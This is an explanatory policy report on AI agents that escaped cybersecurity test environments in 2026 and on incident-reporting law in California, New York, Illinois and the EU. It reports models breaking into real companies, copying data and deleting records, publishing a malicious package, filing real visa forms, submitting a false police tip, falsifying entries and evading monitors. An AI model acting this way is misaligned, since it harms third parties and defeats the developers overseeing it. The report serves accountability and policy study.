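Two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began to search its records for similar incidents. It found break-ins at three organisations and disclosed them a week later. Google learned at about the same time that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, but told the public only in September, when a newspaper asked. The same outside tester had run both companies' tests, and a similar fault had let both models out of the test environment.

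### A search of 141,006 test runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude, its AI model, might have reached the internet. In these tests, Claude has to break into a simulated computer system and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, a security-testing company, had built the tests that went wrong. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

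Six runs led to real break-ins. In four of them, Claude attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude put a harmful software package on a public website for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and one of them gave Claude a way into a security firm. In the last run, a model entered a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

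Anthropic started the search on Thursday 23 July, halted its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by Friday. On Monday it told Irregular and contacted the organisations, though it took longer to reach one of them. The two it reached first hadn't noticed anything, even though the earliest incidents dated from April, and might never have found out without the search.

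### What the first search missed

The search had relied on AI agents, which overlooked a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while collecting files for METR, the nonprofit that had examined OpenAI's attack. They recorded a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is only mildly reassuring, because the search's designers already knew what those four looked like, and even a search that misses a quarter of such incidents would have about a 32% chance of finding all four.

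Anthropic also revised its account of the first three incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and admits that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on Claude's own statements. The July post mentioned access to a database, while the later assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. One model had stopped by itself, but that now seems to have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript.

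Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Quick disclosure still seems the right choice, since the affected companies could change their passwords in July without knowing why Claude had attacked them. But Anthropic could have published the events just as quickly and explained Claude's behaviour later.

Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate for eight weeks, with the option of an extension. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. The investigators at OpenAI had six days and were limited to a period that OpenAI chose.

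### Visa applications and a murder tip

After looking for serious break-ins, Anthropic looked for milder cases in which Claude had used real websites in ways nobody intended, and published these on 9 October. Hoefer describes one in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it.

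PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that a State Department official confirmed that 19 visa applications were filed in August 2025 and another in May 2026. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic told the department about them on 8 October, at least 13 months after the first 19 were filed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police* reports that the FTC dated Anthropic's discovery of the incidents involving government systems to late September.

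In another case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone near the scene. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the police call the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

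Anthropic told the police about the tip 81 days after it was made, but did not know about it for the first 72. Better monitoring would have shortened that delay. After that, the timing was up to Anthropic, and it took nine days. That is slow for such a simple message, especially as the company had contacted the victims of the July break-ins in three.

But if critics measure delay only from the day of the event, a company that searches its old records will look worse the further back it goes, while a competitor that never searches will have no delays to explain. It would be fairer to measure the delay from the day of discovery and to ask separately why discovery took so long.

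Anthropic said it had notified every agency involved but didn't name them. The State Department gave the number of visa applications, and the police gave the dates for the false tip. Notifying the affected parties therefore let them check their systems and also add facts that the company had left out.

### Google's seven weeks

The Gemini break-ins happened in May. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Irregular told Google about them in late July. Google confirmed them on 18 September, at least seven weeks later, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities, but it is unclear when.

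Google probably learned of its own incident because Anthropic, a competitor, had conducted a review. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until that review. Irregular's spokesperson, quoted in Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*, says that "all relevant labs were notified in late July". If Hugging Face had not disclosed the attack on its systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to announce its part, and Anthropic and Google might not have known they had anything to report.

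Google gave two main reasons for not going public, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google said it didn't consider the incidents misalignment, because Gemini stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company, and that the companies had suffered no harm.

The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic's model also stopped but usually carried on when Anthropic reran it. Three stops are better evidence than one, but Google would need to do similar reruns to show that Gemini stops reliably. Even if it does, Gemini had already entered the companies' systems before it stopped.

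The second reason is stronger. Anthropic had described the same fault in Irregular's tests on 30 July, so other developers could learn the main technical lesson without hearing from Google. But the public still didn't know that a fourth large developer had the problem. Only Google and Irregular had given assurances that nobody was harmed, while the three companies remained unnamed.

Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty. But a company that offers a bounty has invited people to look for weaknesses, and Gemini's task was to attack a company that didn't exist. Uber's security chief had also called a data theft a bug bounty. The major difference is that he hid the theft from federal investigators, while Google says it informed the authorities.

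Meta's case became public sooner, but also with a journalist's help. The Information reported the story first, according to the software developer Simon Willison. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems during one of Irregular's tests. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

### What Irregular could say

Irregular had also run a test in which OpenAI's models reached the internet, so it was in the best position to say how many incidents there had been. In August it published *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which it said it had timed to follow public comments from "all relevant customers" out of respect for their processes. Google, which by Irregular's account would already have known, had made no public comment. A reader would naturally have concluded that no other customer had an incident to disclose.

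The post didn't give a total either. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the post used phrases such as "several" and "a handful", and that Irregular argued in it that the cases weren't materially separate incidents because they came from one evaluation scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents into one. Irregular also wrote that it had no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems, which was irrelevant because the models had broken into other companies. Earlier, Irregular had declined to tell The Record whether any cases remained undisclosed.

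It is unclear how much of this silence Irregular's contracts required, since respect for a customer's process isn't the same as a legal duty. But evaluators commonly treat this kind of information as secret. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into four levels of sensitivity and puts "internal incidents" in the highest, along with release dates and details of how companies train their models. Developers would probably not give outsiders access to unreleased models without some promise of confidentiality.

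In this case, the secrecy also protected the evaluator. Irregular had helped cause the incidents, and ComplexDiscovery reports that investors had valued it at $450 million in September 2025. It had good commercial reasons to describe several break-ins as one problem it had already solved. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular did cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

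A contract could keep the model's details secret and still allow the evaluator to warn affected parties, inform a regulator and publish the number of incidents. But even a number can reveal a client. If Irregular had said in August that four customers were affected, when only three had spoken publicly, journalists would have called all its other customers. Google would have had to confirm, refuse to answer or lie. That might have been good for the public, but the next developer might hire an evaluator that publishes nothing. These terms would therefore work better if they applied to every evaluator.

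The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that also tests frontier models, was more open about its own incidents in August. It named the models, said how many incidents there were and when it detected them, and promised an independent review. It also told The Record that it had notified the people and platforms affected. But AISI doesn't depend on developers' fees, so it risked less by publishing.

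### Whether publishing cost more

| Incident | Who found it | What prompted disclosure | From discovery to notice | Consequence for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement | Its own search | 3 days, longer for one organisation | Pauses in testing and some training, questions from Congress |
| Anthropic: January break-in | Anthropic, while collecting files for METR | Its own search | Before publication, exact delay unclear | A much larger search |
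| Anthropic: visa applications | Anthropic | Its own search | Probably one to three weeks | A public warning from a White House task force |
| Anthropic: false police tip | Anthropic | Its own search | 9 days | Criticism from the police, end of the test |
| Google: three companies | Irregular told Google | Questions from The Wall Street Journal | Unclear | Press criticism, changes to its tests |
| Meta: one company | Unclear | A report in The Information | Unclear | Press coverage |

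Axios reported the pauses in the first row in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The pauses were partly Anthropic's own choice, so they aren't simply a penalty for being open.

On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic for its logs and for answers to a long list of questions. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. He asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its container, and whether the company could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A fourth incident became known soon afterwards.

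Casar based part of his criticism on details Anthropic had supplied, such as its admission that a model had recognised the danger of an action and then talked itself out of it. Google's short confirmation offered much less to quote. He also complained that nobody outside Anthropic could test its claims while it withheld the logs. Anthropic had withheld most of them to protect the affected organisations, but outsiders still had to take its word. METR's investigation could settle some of the dispute without making the victims' data public.

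Google's silence also drew criticism. In November, Fischer and Presta cited its delay as an example of why governments need reporting rules, and they called Anthropic's report comprehensive. Anthropic faced more detailed questions than Google, but its openness also earned it some credit.

This is too little evidence to show that publishing caused the extra scrutiny. Anthropic disclosed more incidents than Google, and some were more serious, with copied data and deleted records. Its October cases involved government agencies, which can complain more publicly than an unnamed company. Anthropic also filed for a public share offering that month, which gave investors and journalists another reason to examine it. Irregular's tests come closest to a fair comparison because the developers had the same evaluator and the same fault, but the damage still differed.

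The cases are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens. Companies whose systems an AI agent has entered may not notice for months. A developer can know about such a break-in for seven weeks without the public finding out, and an honest search can miss a serious incident. One example is enough to establish each of these points, but three developers are too few to estimate how much a company loses on average by reporting.

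### Tens of thousands of events

In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of events in which their models had got around monitors or other safeguards. Mother Jones, which relayed the report, added that these came from internal safety tests in which the companies deliberately provoke such behaviour. Axios' sources said that most of the results weren't public and that the events weren't known to have caused tangible harm.

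The number may reflect the testing more than the models, though it sounds alarming next to the handful of incidents that the companies had published. In an adversarial test, somebody tries to make the model misbehave, so a developer that tries harder will get more bad results even if its models are no more dangerous.

Ignoring test events entirely would still be a mistake, because all of the break-ins at Anthropic, Google and Meta began in a test. A useful count would separate events that stayed inside the test from those that reached somebody else's system, and would include how many of the contained events came close to getting out.

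The total also depends on the stage of the review at which someone counts. Anthropic's search first found 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and ended with four serious break-ins and a group of milder cases. If somebody had leaked the first number, it would have looked like a catastrophe. "Tens of thousands" may likewise include many harmless events, duplicates or false alarms.

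People who agree on the facts can still count incidents differently. Anthropic's four break-ins took place in seven test runs. Irregular treats its part in the various companies' incidents as one issue. The 20 visa applications could be one incident or 20. Lemieux and Abouzeid count repeated departures of the same kind as one incident, and find 18 in their study of 2026. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Neither list can include incidents that nobody has disclosed, and Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that theirs can't show how often such behaviour occurs.

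Suppose two developers each run a million tests in a year. The first developer's agents break their limits in 100 tests. The developer searches all its records, finds 80 of these incidents and publishes 40. The second developer's agents break their limits in 500 tests, but this developer searches its records only when somebody complains. It finds ten incidents and publishes the one that a journalist asks about. The second developer seems 40 times safer if judged by published incidents, although its agents break their limits five times as often.

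Incident rates are comparable only if the tests are similar. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. But AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and it counted actions such as creating fake identities, while the six runs at Anthropic were all break-ins. Many of Anthropic's runs may also have had no working internet connection. To find out which models are safer, someone would have to give them the same tasks and access, search every transcript in the same way, and decide beforehand what counts as an incident.

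## Reporting laws in three US states and the European Union

California and the European Union already require AI developers to report some incidents to a government office, and New York and Illinois will follow at the beginning of 2027. But according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of that year's incidents only from independent researchers, government testers, the developers and the companies whose systems the agents had entered. The state laws probably didn't require developers to report any of these incidents, and it is still disputed whether the European law did.

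### What the laws require

The three state laws share a definition of a reportable incident but set different deadlines.

| Law | Takes effect | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be seriously hurt | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model |
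| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | The same as California | 72 hours | Little more than the date and a brief summary |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Beginning of 2027 | Frontier developers | The same as California | 72 hours | Little more than the date and a brief summary |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | "Serious incidents" | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the Code of Practice | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |

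The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. So when Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a weakness in another company's systems, Meta's only guidance on timing was the act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

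The fines differ much more than the deadlines. California can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the EU, the limit is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

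In the earlier model of reporting and silence, a $1 million penalty for concealment and a 10% chance of discovery made reporting worthwhile only if it cost the company less than about $0.11 million. That is roughly California's position. The EU's maximum penalty for a company with $20 billion in annual sales is $600 million, which would make reporting worthwhile if it cost less than about $67 million. The payroll incident, at $50 million, would therefore be worth reporting in Europe but far too costly to report in California.

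Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year of European enforcement. He thinks ordering a company to stop using a system until it can prove compliance might hurt the company more than a fine.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature put four kinds of event in its definition:

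- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

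The first three all require actual harm. If a thief copied a company's most capable model, the company wouldn't have to report the theft to California until somebody was hurt as a result. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that this bar is far too high for such a simple report. The government will usually have already heard about an event that has killed people or destroyed a billion dollars' worth of property.

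The payroll incident wouldn't qualify either. Nobody was injured, and the agent didn't have to deceive anyone to leave the test, because an engineer had switched off the filter. Data-breach laws might still require somebody to warn the 3,000 people in the records, but the state office that collects reports about frontier AI might never learn that an agent had taken the records.

### The Hugging Face breach

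The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena find each of its conditions uncertain.

The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. Or they may have been using every available means to solve the task, without trying to hide anything. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public accounts didn't settle this. The falsified entries that outside investigators found in August make deception more plausible, but an agent can falsify an entry without intending to evade its developer's monitoring.

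The attack also had to happen outside a test designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks in a closed environment. It wasn't testing whether the models would deceive it or attack a real company, so Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met. Some exception for tests is necessary, because developers might otherwise have to report much of the misbehaviour they provoke on purpose.

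Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining condition the hardest to satisfy. The attack on Hugging Face did limited financial damage, far short of the 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, specified in California's law. An agent that can attack a company by itself could do more harm, but they point out that most improvements in AI could also lead to more harm.

A reasonable argument on the other side is that California's definition of catastrophic risk specifically lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. Both describe the Hugging Face incident quite well. The incident lacked the scale, but the law doesn't define how much closer to 50 deaths an event has to bring us before the risk has "materially increased".

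California officials said the breach fell below the threshold, according to GovAI. Arnold and Llerena say only that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. The officials' reading seems more natural, but it means that hundreds of agents can break into another company's systems without the developer having to send the state even a short description.

### Avoiding the discovery

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days of discovering it. To identify an incident in the fourth category, the developer must first establish that the model deceived it, which usually takes an investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because incident reports are meant to produce such information.

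It also gives the developer a reason not to investigate. Suppose an agent's summary of its own work doesn't match the logs, and the agent may have made a mistake or been hiding something. An investigation would cost $0.5 million and lead to repairs worth $1 million on average, so it would normally be worth doing. But there is a 30% chance that it would show deception serious enough to report, and reporting would cost the company $5 million in legal fees, further inquiries and lost business. That adds $1.5 million to the average cost of investigating. The company would then expect to lose $1 million if it investigates, and nothing under this law if it doesn't.

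A careful company might investigate anyway, because it wants to know whether its models are deceiving it. A less careful one can avoid reporting without breaking the law. Its engineers can call the mismatch a "summary error" and move on to the next test, and nobody can easily prove later that they knew better. The developer's first explanation may also be honest but wrong. Anthropic changed its account of Claude's break-ins after rerunning parts of the transcripts, and it might never have rerun them if it had been satisfied with its first analysis.

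A duty to report that begins with suspicion would remove part of this incentive not to investigate. If a developer must report the mismatch itself, it can't avoid the report by not investigating. The European Code of Practice partly does this, because it covers cases in which a developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused serious harm, as well as cases in which it has established this.

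But the company might then avoid comparing summaries with logs, and the same problem would arise one step earlier. The AI Act has an advantage here. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty in Article 55 to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents. A company that never looks for incidents may be violating the duty to keep track of them, even if it has nothing to report. This duty is similar to the duty to monitor that Arlen and Kraakman recommended, and it has the same weakness.

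California's requirement is weaker. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for not following it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena also warn about duties of this kind. If the law requires a company to report its assessments but sets no minimum standard for them, the company can assess less so that it has less to report.

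### In defence of a high threshold

The strict definition does have advantages. The Frontier Model Forum's worry about too many reports is serious. If developers had to report 20,000 internal safety test results a year and an official spent two hours on each, the state would need about 23 full-time staff just to read them.

Reporting also takes up engineers' time, and an engineer who has to write to three states and the European Commission has less of it for repairing the filter. If the laws use different definitions, lawyers have to check every strange event against each one. New York and Illinois avoided adding to that problem by copying California's definition. The burden of reporting would probably be heavier for a small developer than for OpenAI.

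A state office that collects detailed reports also becomes a target for attackers. If it held descriptions of unfixed flaws that could let AI models escape several companies' test environments, one breach could expose all of them. Collecting less information limits what a breach can expose. Officials may also pass reports to other agencies, and each additional recipient adds some risk.

These are good reasons not to demand a full investigation of every strange event, but weaker reasons not to require a four-line notice, which is nearly all that the state laws require. Such a notice takes little effort to write and needn't include anything an attacker could use. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest narrow definitions for the most demanding disclosures and much broader ones for simple reports. The broader definitions would cover events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in fields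 such as biology or cyberattack, or that reveal a failure of safety or security.

They would handle the volume by letting companies report many events together at regular intervals, without naming anyone. An agency with the power to adjust the rules could also stop requiring reports of a type of event once it understood that type well. For the 20,000 test results, officials might need a day to read a quarterly table of what the models did and how often. Urgent events would still need separate reports, and someone would have to decide which events are urgent.

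A narrow threshold would also be easier to defend if it were clear. Companies can plan for a rule that, for example, requires a report whenever an agent enters an outside organisation's system without permission. California's fourth category is both narrow and vague, so a company may have to pay for a lengthy legal analysis to establish that it need not file a short report.

### After a developer files a report

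In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public-records law. The office and the Attorney General may send a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

The summaries of risks from internal use are more restricted. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to staff who need them, and doesn't list them among the documents the office may share. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing. Early signs that a model could threaten national security may well appear while the developer is still using it internally, and the federal government has more expertise and authority to deal with them than a state does. They cite Illinois as a state where the information might stay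 within one agency. The states could let a few federal officials read these documents without making them public.

The public will get an annual summary from California, beginning in 2027. The summary must be anonymised and aggregated, and must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's reporting threshold is so high that the first summary might cover one incident or none, and a summary of a single incident could include very little detail without identifying the developer.

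In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that companies give them. Article 78(5) lets them share this information with regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena see this as an opportunity for the United States. If a San Francisco company sends the AI Office a report that California had no right to demand, the AI Office could tell American officials about it.

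The Commission also says in its reporting template that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That should make it a little easier for a company's lawyers to approve one, although regulators can still investigate the facts it contains.

### Could anyone outside tell that a report was late?

Suppose three developers each report one critical safety incident to California in the same year. Two file within 15 days of discovery, and the third waits 90 days. Readers of the public summary learn that developers reported three critical safety incidents, but not that one report was delayed.

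The state might not notice that a report is late. The deadline runs from the day the developer discovered the incident, but the report doesn't have to include that date, only the date of the incident itself. A report filed in September about a June incident could be three months late, or it could be on time because the developer discovered the incident a week earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic have both discovered incidents months after they happened, so a late discovery would be believable. An official would have to ask for the date of discovery and then find some way to check it.

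It would be just as hard to tell whether a report was complete. California lets a developer amend its report when it learns more, but doesn't require it to. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders wanted to know about the Hugging Face breach, such as how difficult the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the attack, whether there had been similar incidents before, and how soon it warned the affected parties. A developer could leave out all of this and still meet the law's requirements. The European code is much better here because it calls for a chain of events, an analysis of the cause and regular updates, but the public doesn't see those either.

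In September, after researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had filled a German wiki with their own messages, the European Commission received questions about OpenAI's incident reporting. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but declined to say when. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks by then, so the public could have learned from the date whether the company had informed Brussels promptly or only once journalists were asking.

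Keeping that date secret seems to have protected little besides OpenAI's reputation and perhaps the Commission's own inquiries. Publishing the date wouldn't have helped anyone copy what the agents did. If the Commission was worried about prejudicing an investigation, it could have promised to publish the date afterwards.

OpenAI may not have had to report the wiki incident. The agents were allowed to read the site but not to write on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, and messages on a nearly abandoned wiki are much less serious than the harms that the AI Act lists. A company deserves some credit for reporting more than it has to, but outsiders can't give it any if they don't know when it reported.

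Even someone who suspected that a report was late might not know where to complain. The AI Office runs a complaints tool, but Help Net Security notes that it doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel, and insiders can use the whistleblower tool. The owner of a hacked website may fit neither description. In California, members of the public can report critical safety incidents. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

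Even the Commission has had trouble telling what is missing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November that she had seen the companies' incident reports but had no overall picture. She said she had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Readers of annual summaries, who can't demand documents as the Commission can, are even less able to tell how many incidents there were.

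The regulators could publish the dates of each incident, its discovery and the filing of the report, and say whether the developer later corrected the report. The dates might help someone guess the company, but that risk seems acceptable because they would also show whether companies meet their deadlines.

### The first European case

According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their summer incidents before announcing them. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and it announced the incident the next day. If the officials are right, OpenAI easily met even the code's five-day limit. The dispute since then has been about what the companies told the Commission and whether the law required them to tell it anything.

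The AI Office couldn't enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August, three weeks after the attack. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information to AI developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such a request is a preliminary step. The developer can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, and if the answers aren't enough, the office can evaluate the model itself. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

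On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Relaying the story, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) adds that the AI Office had judged the documents the companies provided voluntarily to be insufficient and had asked for more. Fischer and Presta instead apply this finding to the incident report OpenAI filed about Hugging Face. The difference could matter because an incomplete report might violate Article 55, while an incomplete voluntary briefing probably wouldn't.

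According to ECO, the office then wrote to both companies on 6 November to ask how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. That was nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So the investigation that the press reported in October wasn't yet formal, and the Commission hadn't found that either company broke the law.

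#### Was it a "serious incident"?

An incident is serious under the AI Act if it leads to one of four kinds of harm. As DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition, these are

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights; and
- serious harm to property or the environment.

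DLA Piper adds that many of these terms are vague or undefined. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, which caused none of these harms. The Commission has issued guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. Herbosch (2026), however, concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

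One possible route is data protection, which is a fundamental right in the EU. The agents took some private data and credentials, so the breach might count if the data belonged to people in Europe and somebody had failed to protect it as the law requires. The duty to report would then depend on whose data was on the server, and the same attack on a server that held only American weather records might not count.

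The dispute may matter less in practice for OpenAI than it seems, because the company signed the Code of Practice, which sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and notified the AI Office. The definition would matter more in court if the Commission tried to fine a company that had never signed the code and had reported nothing.

#### Does the Act cover tests?

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. He thinks it is a stretch to say that an agent's escape from a test means the developer has put it into service. The people who wrote the law did not have this problem in mind.

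An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office won't enforce the Act during testing but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

The Commission's comparison is persuasive as policy, because an exemption for experiments makes little sense once the experiment has reached someone else's server. It is less certain as a reading of the law, since an escape doesn't obviously turn a test into a product. The Commission may have a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them as well as selling them. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On this argument,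 the company's mistake came before the escape, and the Commission wouldn't have to show that the agent was ever on the market.

EU officials say their rules already give regulators the tools they need, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks that developers must address, but the definition of a serious incident mentions neither. A company may therefore have to prepare for an agent's escape without having to report an escape that does no serious harm. The Commission could ask legislators to fix this mismatch instead of relying on non-binding guidance.

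### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends changes in the EU and the American states. One is to create safe harbors that reward companies for reporting early. The others would change what developers have to report, keep and repair.

Kara would require reports of near misses, and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Naming those stages in European law would settle the argument about testing, at least for future incidents. It would change less in California than it appears to, because reports there must already state whether an incident involved internal use. The main obstacle in California is the requirement for injury, catastrophe or proven deception, so a new category for near misses would matter more. That category would have to be fairly precise, because an engineer can recognise "an agent tried to reach an outside system and a filter stopped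 it" but not "an event that could have become catastrophic".

Requiring companies to report near misses would also increase the number of reports, but Arnold and Llerena's idea of regular, combined reporting would help. A developer could report actual break-ins immediately and list blocked attempts every quarter. If the list were unusually short, an inspector would have reason to ask how the company had searched.

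He also wants laws to specify which data developers must preserve. OpenAI could find the Medicare breach in August because it still had its records from June. Signatories to the European code must keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but that does little to preserve logs that nobody has yet connected to an incident. Keeping every log for five years would be expensive and would create a large store of sensitive data. A law could instead require developers to keep ordinary logs for a shorter period, perhaps a year, and to keep everything as soon as someone suspects an incident. That would have covered most of the 2026 cases.

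Logs are also more useful if people can tell whose agent they describe. Kara recommends more reliable attribution, which means tracing an agent's actions to the developer responsible. With it, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI within days of the attack, and any duty to report would have started sooner. Concealment would also be riskier, because a developer could no longer count on the victim failing to trace the attack to it.

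Kara would require an independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Neither the state laws nor the AI Act requires one now. The outsiders who examined the Hugging Face attack worked on terms they had agreed with OpenAI, and a company could legally have refused to let them in. Under a legal requirement, investigators wouldn't need the company's permission, but someone would have to pay them, and the few people with the necessary skills often work for developers or depend on them for access.

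Under the brief's last recommendation, developers would have to plan how to fix the failures after the investigation, regulators would check that they had fixed them, and other companies would receive the lessons. If this had applied to OpenAI in May, when a team noticed the first message board, an official might have called in June to ask what the company had done about it.

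## The US government in late 2026: from threatened consequences to liability relief

When the incidents of 2026 came to light, no federal law had been written to make frontier developers report them. The Trump administration first responded with a voluntary accord, then warned that reporting was compulsory. By November, it was advising regulators to be lenient after cyberattacks that used AI, hoping companies would tell the government more.

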